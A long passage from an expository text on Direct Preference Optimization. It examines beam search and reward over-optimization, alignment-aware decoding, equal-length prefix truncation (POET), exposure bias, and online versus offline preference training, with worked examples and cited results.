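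One post was about a woman who had pricked her hand on a used syringe at work. With 20 beams, the model wrote a reasonable summary and then copied out the post almost word for word. Copying 300 tokens lowers the log-probability by only 3 nats if each has probability 0.99, whereas stopping after the summary lowers it by 6.9 nats if the end marker has probability 0.1%. The output with the copy then scores higher than the summary alone, unless starting and ending the copy subtracts more than 3.9 nats. A narrow beam would probably drop such a candidate at the first words of the copy, which are unlikely.

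Researchers already knew that wide beams harmed older text generators. According to *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020), many blamed this on a bias towards short sentences. The DPO model instead produced text that was too long, as Park and colleagues' models did under ordinary decoding.

Rafailov and colleagues interpret the failure as over-optimization of the learned reward. Choosing the highest of many imperfect scores tends to select an overrated candidate. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) estimate the size of this effect in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*. Suppose one of $n$ candidates is right, its true score is $\Delta$ higher than the others', and every observed score contains independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Noise then raises the score of the top-scoring wrong candidate by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$. If $\Delta = 2\sigma$, this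 increase exceeds the true difference once there are more than about eight candidates.

One study tested beam search over whole reasoning steps on reasoning problems, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When a model's own confidence scored the steps, widening the beam from one to four left accuracy flat for one model and lowered it by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the others. When a separate reward model scored the steps in the same search, accuracy rose by 3.4 to 8.9 points, so the difference came from the quality of the scores.

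A DPO model's score is probably least reliable on text unlike its training pairs, and wider beams reach more of that text. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that DPO's implicit reward fits its training data about as well as a separate reward model does. On five kinds of unfamiliar data, its accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. This loss is modest on ordinary test pairs, but a search selects the highest-scoring text it finds, including text whose score is wrong. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced such errors to the implicit reward's dependence on specific tokens. Raising the reward for one response can leave the reward for a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it.

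The summarization experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the learned reward, because beam search also maximizes the reference model's log-probability, and that model probably gives copied text a high probability too. The failure isn't specific to DPO, since a model trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, failed in a similar way. Two beams made its summaries better and shorter, but wider beams made them worse and longer.

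The gain from five beams is equally hard to attribute. The single-beam decoder sampled at temperature 1, so part of the gain may come from less randomness. The comparison also covers only DPO models. Beam search on the SFT model would have shown how much of the gain depends on preference training.

### Choosing the token that training raised most

A decoder can also remove the reference model's influence. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (AAD; Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) runs the DPO model alongside the SFT model it started from. At each position, AAD discards every token whose probability under the DPO model is less than a tenth of the top token's. It then picks the remaining token with the highest ratio of DPO to SFT probability.

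Suppose A and B are the two plausible next tokens, and C is an unlikely one:

| Token | SFT probability | DPO probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.199 | 0.395 | 1.98 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.005 | 5.00 |

Greedy decoding selects A, which is still the most likely token. AAD selects B, because training doubled its probability and cut A's by a quarter. C has the highest ratio, but its probability is below the filter's threshold of 0.06. In the token equation, the DPO probability combines a token's effect on the expected reward with the higher probability the SFT model originally gave A, and the ratio keeps only the effect on the expected reward.

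The ratio can overturn a strong SFT preference even when the gain in reward is tiny. If the response ended at this token and $\beta$ were 0.1, the two ratios would correspond to a reward difference of 0.10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater would then choose B only 52% of the time.

Without the filter, AAD would often pick tokens like C, where a tiny change in probability produces a large ratio. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO with a weaker KL constraint gives a small set of tokens probabilities very different from the reference model's. When the DPO model gives one token a probability above 91%, no other token can pass the filter, and AAD picks the same token as greedy decoding.

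Berdoz and colleagues tested AAD on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion, using six preference datasets. They ran DPO on a tenth of the training pairs and updated small added matrices (LoRA) instead of all the weights. Stronger reward models scored the answers. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter Llama's average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

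| Decoder | UltraFeedback | Argilla | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, greedy | 0.87 | 1.72 | −1.13 |
| DPO model, greedy | 0.98 | 2.55 | −1.08 |
| DPO model, better of two samples | 1.06 | 3.16 | −0.91 |
| Emulated fine-tuning | 1.27 | 4.65 | −0.98 |
| AAD | 2.22 | 5.90 | −0.34 |

A reward model trained on the same tenth of the data chose the better of two samples. Emulated fine-tuning multiplies the SFT model's probability by the fourth power of the ratio of the DPO model's probability to the SFT model's, so it amplifies DPO's changes without discarding the SFT model's preferences.

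On UltraFeedback, DPO barely improved greedy answers, but AAD produced much better answers using the same two models. Across all models and datasets, AAD beat greedy decoding of the DPO model in 60% to 99% of comparisons.

AAD's gain depended heavily on the choice of reference model. When Berdoz and colleagues contrasted the DPO model with a smaller Llama chat model instead of its own SFT model, the score on the Skywork dataset was at most 13.1, compared with 13.6 for greedy decoding and 19.3 for AAD with the SFT model. This is good evidence that the gain comes from what DPO changed, and that contrasting two arbitrary models isn't enough.

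### Judges, humans and length

Reward models give high scores to some kinds of text for poor reasons, so AAD also needs to be tested with other judges. On AlpacaEval prompts, GPT-4 Turbo preferred AAD to greedy decoding 71.5% of the time for the 7B model of OLMo-2, a family of public models from 2024 with full DPO training, and 75.2% of the time for the 13B model. On the smaller Qwen3 model trained on the Nectar dataset, AAD had a win rate of only 44% against greedy decoding.

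Forty people also made 502 comparisons of answers from a 3B Llama model. They preferred AAD to greedy decoding 58.7% of the time and to the better of two samples 73.5% of the time. If the comparisons were spread evenly over the ten pairings of the five decoders, each figure is based on about 50 judgments and has a standard error of 6 or 7 points, which makes the lead over greedy decoding uncertain.

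The AlpacaEval win rates appear not to be corrected for length, and AAD could easily lengthen answers. In the previous section's example, the end marker's ratio would be 0.5, so AAD would avoid stopping as long as any other token passed the filter. A length-controlled comparison would show how much of the judges' preference depends on length.

Searching harder for a high ratio makes the output worse again. When Berdoz and colleagues applied beam search to the ratio on Skywork, scores dropped rapidly as the beam widened, even though the ratio doesn't reward text for being likely under the SFT model. This supports the view that the learned reward itself can be exploited. Wider beams helped only when the decoder ignored the SFT model at positions where the next token was nearly certain. Ordinary beam search on the DPO model's probabilities helped little or not at all at any width, which suggests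 that the five-beam result on Reddit summaries doesn't carry over to other models and tasks.

AAD runs two models for every token. On one GPU it generates text at roughly half the speed of greedy decoding, and on two GPUs in parallel at about three quarters. Using the same computation to generate two samples gave worse answers in nearly every test. On Skywork, sampling four answers and selecting the best with the reward model used for evaluation matched AAD, but took about twice the computation. On Argilla and Nectar, even 50 samples didn't match it.

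### Preference information that sampling leaves unused

AAD's gains show that the DPO and SFT models together contained preference information that ordinary decoding of the DPO model didn't express. This agrees with the RewardBench results on stored text.

The gains from a better decoder can be largest where DPO changed the model too little, so they don't show that training optimized the loss correctly. When Berdoz and colleagues updated all the weights of the 3B Llama, AAD's win rate over greedy decoding fell from 86% to 70% on UltraFeedback and from 72% to 61% on Skywork. On HH-RLHF, emulated fine-tuning now beat AAD in 65% of comparisons.

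The PPO results are harder to explain. AAD raised PPO's score from 2.1 to 4.5 on Argilla but lowered it from 7.2 to 3.0 on Skywork. Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to PPO optimizing the text directly, which doesn't preserve the probability gap that AAD uses. But the token equation holds at the optimum of the RLHF objective regardless of the training method, so at least one of these PPO models was probably far from that optimum.

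A score can also rank responses accurately but be nearly useless for generating them. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, yet the model didn't generate a single correct route, even for networks in its training data.

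Razin and colleagues prove that a model can score all correct responses above all incorrect ones by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of the correct responses rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For a margin of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, that limit is about 22,000. If correct responses started with a total probability of $10^{-12}$, they would end with at most about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, and sampling would almost never produce one. Decoding by the ratio would help only if the model also gave higher scores to promising partial responses, which the loss doesn't require.

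When a decoder finds better text, further training on that text can let the model keep some of the improvement without the decoder. Berdoz and colleagues ran DPO again with AAD's answers as the preferred responses and the model's own samples as the dispreferred ones. On UltraFeedback, the retrained models' greedy answers beat the original DPO model's in 58% to 62% of comparisons. Generating them took only the usual computation for running one model. After a second round of training, the figure returned to 50%.

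## Cutting both responses to the same opening length

The first words of an answer strongly influence the rest, because the model continues from them. DPO's score is a sum over all tokens, so a gain in the last paragraph counts as much as an equal gain in the first sentence.

In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) use "reward-generation gap" to mean the mismatch between the objectives of methods like DPO and the way models generate text. They think one cause is that these objectives neglect how responses open. Their remedy changes only the data. Before training, they cut both responses in each pair to the length of the shorter one.

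### A lower loss with the same opening

Suppose a preferred response has 250 tokens. Training doesn't change the log-probabilities of the first 50 tokens but raises those of the other 200 by 0.1 nats each, while the dispreferred response's log-probability stays the same. The preferred response's log-ratio grows by 20 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 2, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127.

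The model still opens its answers as it did before training. Teacher forcing scored the 200 improved tokens after the stored opening, which the model may never write. If it gives each of the 50 tokens in that opening a probability of 0.7, it writes the exact opening about once in 56 million attempts. Part of the improvement may carry over to similar contexts, because the model uses the same weights for them, but the loss doesn't measure how much. The pair's gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, so it now does little to improve the opening.

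Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, propose a loss that compares the two responses one position at a time and adds up the separate losses. In the example, the first 50 positions would then keep their weight of 0.5 however much the later ones improved. The drawback is that the 37th token of one response may have nothing to do with the 37th token of the other.

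The example is an extreme case. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* compared three chat models from 2024 with their DPO-trained versions, and the KL divergence per token was largest at the start of the response. Ordinary DPO therefore does change openings, and more than later text, but it is unclear whether it changes them enough.

### Exposure bias

Xiao and colleagues argue that openings matter partly because of exposure bias. Under teacher forcing, a model learns to continue text from a dataset, but when it generates, it continues its own text. A mistake can lead to a context unlike any in training, where further mistakes are more likely. Suppose a model makes a mistake at 1% of tokens in familiar contexts. A 100-token response then contains one mistake on average if the model always recovers, but 37 if the first mistake ruins every later token. Early mistakes do the most damage because more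 text follows them.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) takes bounds on this effect from imitation learning research. If the average error per token on stored text is $\varepsilon$, the total error of a generated text with $T$ tokens lies between $T\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$. Arora and colleagues had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continue Wikipedia passages, and measured its error against a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia. The total error was 39% above the lower bound with ordinary sampling and 61% above it with greedy decoding. Over several hundred tokens, an excess of 61% is far closer to the lower bound than to the upper one, although the paper describes the growth with length as nearly quadratic.

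He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had found an even smaller effect. They let a model continue either real Wikipedia text or its own text and scored the continuations. Starting from real text improved the scores by less than 1%, and the advantage barely grew as the prefix lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Even after a prefix of shuffled words, the model still wrote fairly good text.

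Researchers still disagree about how much exposure bias matters. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) treats it as a serious flaw of imitation training, while *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that it may matter less for DPO than people believed. But openings can matter even if mistakes never accumulate, because an answer that begins with a refusal usually remains a refusal, and one that begins by misreading the question usually answers the wrong question.

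### How soon two responses differ in quality

Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of openings directly. They define the quality of a prefix as the average reward of the complete responses a model writes from it. They took 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, cut both responses in each pair at various positions, and had models based on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B write several completions of each prefix. A reward model scored the complete responses.

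Completions of the preferred openings scored higher even when the openings were very short. The average difference grew with the length of the opening, but more and more slowly, until longer openings added little to it.

### The method and its theorem

Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training (POET) cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. If the responses have 400 and 100 tokens, it keeps the whole short response and the first 100 tokens of the long one. Training then proceeds with DPO or SimPO as usual, with no new setting to tune.

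Xiao and colleagues support POET with a theorem, which follows from the token equation in the previous section. Adding that equation up over the first $k$ tokens gives

$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{k} \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = V(s_{k+1}) - V(x)$$

Here $V(s_{k+1})$ is the value of the response after $k$ tokens, an average over the ways it might continue. If raters compared two openings by these values, again under the Bradley–Terry model, the DPO loss on the openings would have the same optimum, $\pi^*$, as the loss on whole responses. This is because both openings answer the same prompt, so $V(x)$ cancels.

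The theorem therefore requires labels that compare the values of openings. POET instead reuses the labels of the complete responses and drops the value term, which nobody can compute exactly for a language model.

The two kinds of label can disagree. Suppose a long response has a reward of 2 because it ends with an excellent example, and a short one has a reward of 1. Raters prefer the long response 73% of the time. If its first 100 tokens have a value of 0.5 under typical continuations, raters who judged the openings by value would choose the long response's opening 38% of the time, but POET still trains the model to prefer it.

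Xiao and colleagues argue that the missing term hardly matters because the difference in prefix quality levels off. Their argument concerns averages, so individual pairs can still change order. They also tested more directly whether pairs keep their order, by completing the cut response and comparing the result with the shorter response. The order stayed the same in 91.4% of pairs for the Mistral-based model on UltraFeedback, and in 93.8% and 98.5% of pairs for two datasets that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had generated itself.

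### Large gains and some losses

The table shows the effect of adding POET to DPO. Xiao and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, so the figures aren't comparable with those from a GPT-4 judge. The first two models had only supervised fine-tuning before DPO, and the other two were finished chat models from 2024.

| Model | Length-controlled, DPO | With POET | Raw, DPO | With POET | Arena-Hard, DPO | With POET |
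|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12.9% | 24.7% | 10.6% | 17.7% | 11.2% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.9% | 28.4% | 14.4% | 21.4% | 18.6% | 25.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.9% | 70.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% | 36.3% | 29.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 78.4% | 79.7% | 76.1% | 72.2% | 61.2% | 61.7% |

The gains on the first two models are large on every measure. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, POET raised only the length-controlled win rate. The model's answers became 19% shorter, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the lower raw win rate to the judge's bias toward long answers. That bias could also explain the drop on Arena-Hard, which isn't corrected for length here. But Gemma's answers became 13% shorter without any loss on Arena-Hard, so Llama's shorter answers may have left out something useful.

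Xiao and colleagues' most striking result came from training Mistral and Llama on PKU-SafeRLHF and testing them on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests. The share of safe answers rose from 45.2% to 82.1% for Mistral and from 78.3% to 87.3% for Llama. Openings matter especially for safety because the first few words often show whether a model is refusing or complying. However, a model that refuses everything would score 100% on this test, and Xiao and colleagues don't report how the models treated harmless requests.

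POET also made one SimPO model worse. On the Llama-3-8B-Instruct dataset where cutting reversed the order of 6.2% of pairs, the length-controlled win rate fell by 2.8 points. On two datasets where cutting reversed fewer than 2% of pairs, the win rate rose by 2.0 and 2.9 points. Xiao and colleagues conclude that POET works best when cutting preserves the order. Their Mistral results fit this poorly, since the gain was largest there even though 8.6% of pairs were reversed. They suggest that the true share may be lower, because the Mistral-based model used to complete the UltraFeedback responses hadn't written them and was a poor choice for the task.

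### Better openings or equal lengths?

POET removes late tokens and gives both responses the same number of tokens. The SamPO method of Lu and colleagues only equalizes the number, because it draws tokens at random from throughout the longer response. D2PO, the method of *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, gives earlier tokens more weight without cutting any. It multiplies the log-ratio of token $t$ by $0.98^t$, so the 200th token has less than 2% of the first token's weight.

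Xiao and colleagues compared all three on Mistral-7B. They also tried keeping the first half of each response, which shortens both without making them equal in length. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Change | With DPO | With SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 20.0% |
| SamPO | 22.4% | 19.6% |
| D2PO | 15.1% | 12.5% |
| First half of each response | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| POET | 24.7% | 24.2% |
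| POET, then the first half of what remains | 24.9% | 26.1% |

With DPO, SamPO gained 9.5 points without favouring openings, compared with POET's 11.8. The 2.3-point difference may be noise, since a win rate near 24% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. When Xiao and colleagues shortened responses without equalizing their lengths, they gained at most 4.3 points, whatever share of the responses they kept. Most of the gain with DPO therefore probably comes from equal lengths. Part of it may also come from the fact that both POET and SamPO leave fewer terms in the margin, so pairs keep their weight in the gradient for longer.

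Like SamPO, POET doesn't remove the length incentive completely. In the earlier example where training halves the chance of stopping, the long response leads by 0.70 nats under POET, compared with 0.52 under SamPO and 1.51 under DPO. It still leads under POET because the cut removes its end marker but keeps the short response's.

The SimPO column looks like better evidence for openings. SimPO already averages over length, which would explain why SamPO didn't help, yet POET still gained 4.2 points. But that gain could also come from correcting a length bias that averaging leaves. Later tokens are easier to predict, as both Xiao and colleagues and *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* found, so a longer response tends to have a higher average log-probability. Suppose the first 100 tokens of any response average −0.6 nats and later ones −0.2. A 100-token response then averages −0.6 and a 400-token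 one −0.3, whatever their quality. Drawing 100 random tokens from the long response, as SamPO does, leaves its average near −0.3, while keeping its first 100, as POET does, brings it to −0.6.

POET therefore removes a bias from SimPO that SamPO leaves in place, which could help even if openings had no special importance. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training on the same stretch of late tokens from both responses, but Xiao and colleagues don't report such a test.

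The POET paper shows that models trained with POET write better openings. The SFT model completed openings of various lengths, cut from trained models' answers. At every length, the completions scored higher when the opening came from a POET model than from a model trained in the standard way. But the comparison left out SamPO, so it doesn't show that favouring openings in training caused the improvement.

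The D2PO results are hard to interpret. Its weights favour openings and also nearly equalize length, adding up to 43 for a 100-token response and 50 for a 400-token one, so by either explanation it should have done better here. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* reports tests on three chat models in which D2PO had a higher length-controlled win rate than SamPO in five of six comparisons, by as much as 9.1 points. Four people also compared 400 pairs of Gemma answers. With ties counted as half, they preferred D2PO to DPO 67% of the time on AlpacaEval prompts and 69% on Arena-Hard prompts. Each team's method won in that team's own tests, so whether SamPO or D2PO does better probably depends on the model and the settings.

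The same work found that giving later tokens more weight made models worse than plain DPO. This result also mixes the effect of position with that of length. For example, if each token's weight is 1.01 times the previous one's, the weights of a 400-token response add up to 31 times those of a 100-token response, compared with 4 times if all tokens are weighted equally.

### Half of each response is often enough

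In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked how much of a response training needs. They kept only the opening of each response, measured as a share of its length, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on Skywork, a dataset of 80,000 pairs. They also trained reward models on the cut responses and tested them on RewardBench.

| Share of tokens kept | DPO model, length-controlled win rate | Reward model, Skywork | Reward model, UltraFeedback |
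|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.9% | 75.9% | 73.9% |
| 50% | 25.2% | 75.9% | 73.3% |
| 40% | 24.9% | 76.4% | 71.9% |
| 33% | 23.5% | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| 25% | 21.1% | 69.9% | 63.6% |

Before DPO, the model's win rate was 21.5%. Training on the first 40% of the tokens raised it as much as training on full responses, but training on the first quarter didn't raise it. Language models wrote most of these responses, so Qi and colleagues repeated the reward-model test on Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of responses written by people. The score was 70.1% with full responses and 69.9% with 40% of the tokens, so the pattern isn't limited to generated text.

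These results support the idea that openings contain most of the information in a preference label. But the DPO scores for 40%, 50% and all tokens are practically the same, so the results don't show that discarding the rest improves a model. Qi and colleagues shortened responses without making their lengths equal, so the similar scores fit the view that POET's large gains with DPO came mainly from equal lengths.

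A decoding experiment gives more direct evidence about generated text. Qi and colleagues let a DPO model write the first tokens of each answer and its SFT model write the rest. They compared these answers with ones generated by blending the two models at every token. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the answers that switched models after the opening received higher rewards.

Qi and colleagues see their finding as a warning. If training mostly changes the opening of each answer, a model can do well on benchmarks while the rest of the answer remains poorly aligned with what people want.

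### The same question asked about word types

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, looked for the useful tokens by frequency rather than position. Fifty token types in Llama 3's vocabulary, including "the", commas, line breaks and formatting marks, made up 36% of the tokens in held-out UltraFeedback responses.

The frequent tokens carry little information about which response is better. An existing reward model agreed with human labels on 67.8% of complete HH-RLHF pairs. With only the frequent tokens as input, agreement fell to 51.7%, about chance. Removing the frequent tokens lowered agreement to 61.4%, while removing the same number of random tokens lowered it to 56.7%.

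Saini and colleagues then left the frequent tokens out of DPO's sum but kept them as context. The length-controlled win rate rose from 50.4% to 53.1% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 49.7% to 52.8% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Masking 50 random types didn't help, but this is a weak control because 50 random types from a vocabulary of about 128,000 hardly ever occur. Removing 36% of all tokens at random would be a fairer comparison. The gain also depended on how many types were masked. On Llama, masking about 25 types gave 48.2% and masking about 100 gave 42.7%, both worse than plain DPO.

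Frequent words occur throughout a response, so this finding is compatible with a strong signal in openings. The content words of the first paragraph might matter most, but Saini and colleagues didn't vary position. *GAW-PO* (2026) gives less weight to tokens of the dispreferred response when it estimates that suppressing them would interfere with preferred behaviour, rather than weighting tokens by position or frequency.

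### When the end decides

Mathematics should behave differently, because the step that spoils a solution often comes near the end. Suppose the preferred solution has 200 tokens and the dispreferred one has 300, with its first mistake at token 250. POET cuts the second solution at token 200, which leaves two correct openings, and then trains the model to avoid one of them. By the theorem, the label for such a pair should be close to random, since both openings could lead to the right answer. If the mistake came at token 30, the shortened solution would still contain it, and the cut would not cause this problem.

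Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this limit but add that developers rarely use methods like DPO for such tasks. However, the developers of Violetto, the small mathematics model described earlier, used DPO on worked solutions, and Oi and colleagues list mathematical reasoning among DPO's common uses.

The available scores don't show how much harm cutting would do. POET raised GSM8K accuracy on all four models with SimPO, by 1.4 to 5.2 points, but with DPO it raised accuracy on two and lowered it on two. All these models were trained on general chat, where cutting rarely removes the deciding step of a calculation. Qi and colleagues trained reward models on only the first 40% of each response's tokens. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions rose from 70% to 81% with the Skywork training data and fell from 71% to 67% with UltraFeedback. A reward model can rank some of the benchmark's response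 pairs by style, so neither change shows whether it would detect a late mistake.

A related problem occurs when a model extracts labels from a document as structured output. Two responses may share long stretches of brackets and field names and differ in a single label. The tokens before the first difference cancel, as with two refusals that open with the same words. Cutting the responses to equal length doesn't change this, and it may remove the label that differs. *TAB-PO* (2026) instead adds a term that raises the probability of preferred tokens the model has little confidence in, including shared ones.

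## Training on stored responses compared with training on fresh samples

DPO usually trains offline, on pairs collected before training begins. As the model changes during training, these fixed pairs gradually become less like what it would write. Online training uses new pairs from the current model. The model writes two or more answers to a prompt, a separate reward or preference model picks a better and a worse one, and the model trains on that pair before answering the next prompts. Both kinds of training can use the same loss, so comparing them shows how much the source of the pairs affects the results.

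### Offline training does improve generated text

Xiao and colleagues' tests of POET include each model's scores before preference training, so readers can see what ordinary offline DPO achieved. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard scores and the change in average answer length.

| Model | Who wrote the training pairs | AlpacaEval, before | After DPO | Arena-Hard, before | After DPO | Length |
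|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Other models | 5.3% | 12.9% | 2.6% | 11.2% | +69% |
| Llama-3-8B | Other models | 6.1% | 16.9% | 6.0% | 18.6% | +68% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | The model itself | 28.4% | 65.9% | 19.0% | 36.3% | +3% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | The model itself | 52.6% | 78.4% | 45.4% | 61.2% | +30% |

Every model improved on both benchmarks. Longer answers can't be the whole reason, since the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct more than doubled while its answers grew by only 3%.

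On AlpacaEval, the gains were much larger for the two models that trained on their own responses. This suggests that pairs resembling the model's own writing are more useful. But unlike the others, those two were finished chat models, and their new responses also needed new labels, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from who wrote the pairs.

The choice of stored pairs also matters. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, had a small model label pairs and kept the 30% it was most confident about. Larger models trained on this subset had a higher win rate against the SFT model, as judged by a reward model, than models trained on a full set of human labels. Each result comes from one run, and the SFT models also differed, because each was trained to imitate the responses its own labeller preferred.

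### One loss, two sources of pairs

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, changed only the source of the response pairs. They trained 770-million-parameter T5 models with the IPO loss, both offline and online, on four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpful dialogues, Anthropic's harmless dialogues, and Chatbot Arena conversations.

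The researchers replaced human raters with a judge, an 11-billion-parameter preference model trained on the original labels. The judge relabelled every stored pair. Offline training applied the IPO loss directly to these pairs. For online training, the researchers trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same pairs, then used it to label fresh pairs. Both methods therefore started from the same information about the judge's preferences.

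The judge then compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent, a model trained online with the judge's labels. Tang and colleagues plotted each model's win rate against its KL divergence from the SFT model. This separates how well a method performs at a given divergence from how far it moves the model.

For both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. At the same KL divergence, the online models generally had the higher win rate, and their peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest on the summaries and the helpful dialogues. Poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the difference, because the offline curve pools runs with several learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths, while the online runs all used the same settings.

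### Good classifiers that write worse answers

Tang and colleagues also measured reward accuracy on the stored pairs. It rose from chance to between 60% and 70% in the offline models but stayed near or slightly below 50% in the online models, even though the online models wrote better answers. Among the offline models, too, reward accuracy correlated only weakly with win rate. Chen and colleagues had found a similar divergence between ranking accuracy and win rate late in DPO training.

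Part of this contrast arises because the offline models had trained on the pairs used for the test, while the online models had never seen them. Each accuracy also comes from only 256 pairs, so its standard error is about 3 points and a score slightly below 50% is consistent with chance. But the result still shows that a model can learn to write better answers without learning to rank the stored pairs.

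A likely reason is that each method directly changes only the probabilities of the text it trains on. Online training compares responses the model has just written. The model almost never generates the stored responses, so their probabilities change only as a side effect and may not move in the direction the labels indicate. Offline training directly changes the probabilities of the stored responses, and changes what the model writes as a side effect. The average log-probability of the stored preferred responses fell under both methods, and fell more under offline training.

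Even the online models were far from the optimum of their objective. An optimal model should give its better responses higher implicit rewards, but none of the trained models could rank pairs of their own samples significantly better than chance.

### Why the origin of a pair matters

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because it covers more kinds of response. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because both runs start from the same weights and use the same pairs. When the researchers shuffled the pairs, the model did little better than with ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, so a pair can be slightly out of date and still be useful.

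Better responses didn't solve the problem either. The researchers had a model that was fully trained online write both responses in every pair, and used the judge to label them. A new model trained offline on these pairs was only slightly better than the SFT model, although the model that wrote the responses was very good.

The loss helps explain this. Suppose the SFT model writes rambling summaries and the online model writes concise ones. If both responses in every pair are concise, no pair favours concise over rambling. The model can learn which of two concise summaries is better, but it receives no direct signal to stop rambling.

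Another test fits this explanation. Pairs of an SFT response and a response from a partly trained online model worked better than pairs from two later stages of online training. They worked about as well as the original pairs, which were also close to the SFT model's own writing because it had trained on both responses in each pair. Such pairs can teach the model what is wrong with its current answers.

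The researchers then replaced the IPO loss with plain imitation of the better response in each pair. Online training still did better on two of three datasets, but the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as fresh ones. This makes sense because imitation makes a good response more likely regardless of what the model currently writes, whereas a comparison is most useful when the model might write the worse response.

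Tang and colleagues tested models with up to 11 billion parameters and found that the gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as models grew. The gap between online training and training on shuffled online pairs narrowed faster on two of three datasets. Their results can't show whether either gap would close in much larger models.

The simulated judge is another limitation. It had the same architecture as the preference model, so online training may have exploited biases that the two models shared but people don't have. Online training also used a separate preference model, which took both responses as input together, unlike the policy, and ranked pairs more accurately than a policy of the same size. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the benefit of fresh samples from the benefit of this extra model.

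### Fresh pairs without new information

The online advantage is puzzling because the labels on fresh pairs come from a model trained on the stored pairs, so sampling more responses can't reveal anything new about what people prefer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions online and offline training produce the same model.

The reasoning is similar to the derivation of DPO. The proof holds no matter how few responses the data cover, but it requires perfect optimization and a reward model that can represent exactly the same preferences as the language model.

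In practice, offline and online DPO gave different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries with both methods, using the same settings, starting model and number of updates. Their reward model was the same network with one extra layer, and it scored each response separately, so it could not compare the two responses in a pair. For online DPO, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the training pair consisted of the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest. GPT-4o preferred the online model's summaries to the offline model's. A round of online DPO after offline DPO also improved the model more than a second pass over the stored pairs.

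Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap between online and offline training. All runs used the same form of regularization, so a weaker constraint offline can't explain the whole gap. The number of pairs can't explain it either, since nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate. But the reward model ranked held-out pairs more accurately than a DPO model trained on the same data, and it was better at choosing the best of several summaries.

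One proposed explanation for the difference between online and offline training is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model might learn a simple rule, such as favouring summaries that mention the main question in the post, but a language model has to turn that rule into a choice of word at every position. On this explanation, training the reward model first finds a simple rule, and online training then searches only among models that do well by that rule, while offline training has to search among all possible models.

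One finding that supports this explanation is that a reward model much smaller than the language model chose the best of several summaries about as well as one of the same size as the language model, and a larger one did no better. The explanation also fits the researchers' other results, but they reached it mainly by finding evidence against the alternatives, and they tested it on only one kind of task. They didn't examine whether the reward model had learned a simple rule.

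In another experiment, the stored pairs were the SFT model's own summaries, labelled by GPT-4o. One round of online DPO from the SFT model did about as well as offline DPO, as expected, since both methods trained on the SFT model's samples. Another round of online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model, still improved performance. When the stored pairs come from the starting model, fresh samples begin to help once the model has changed.

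### Coverage that improves during training

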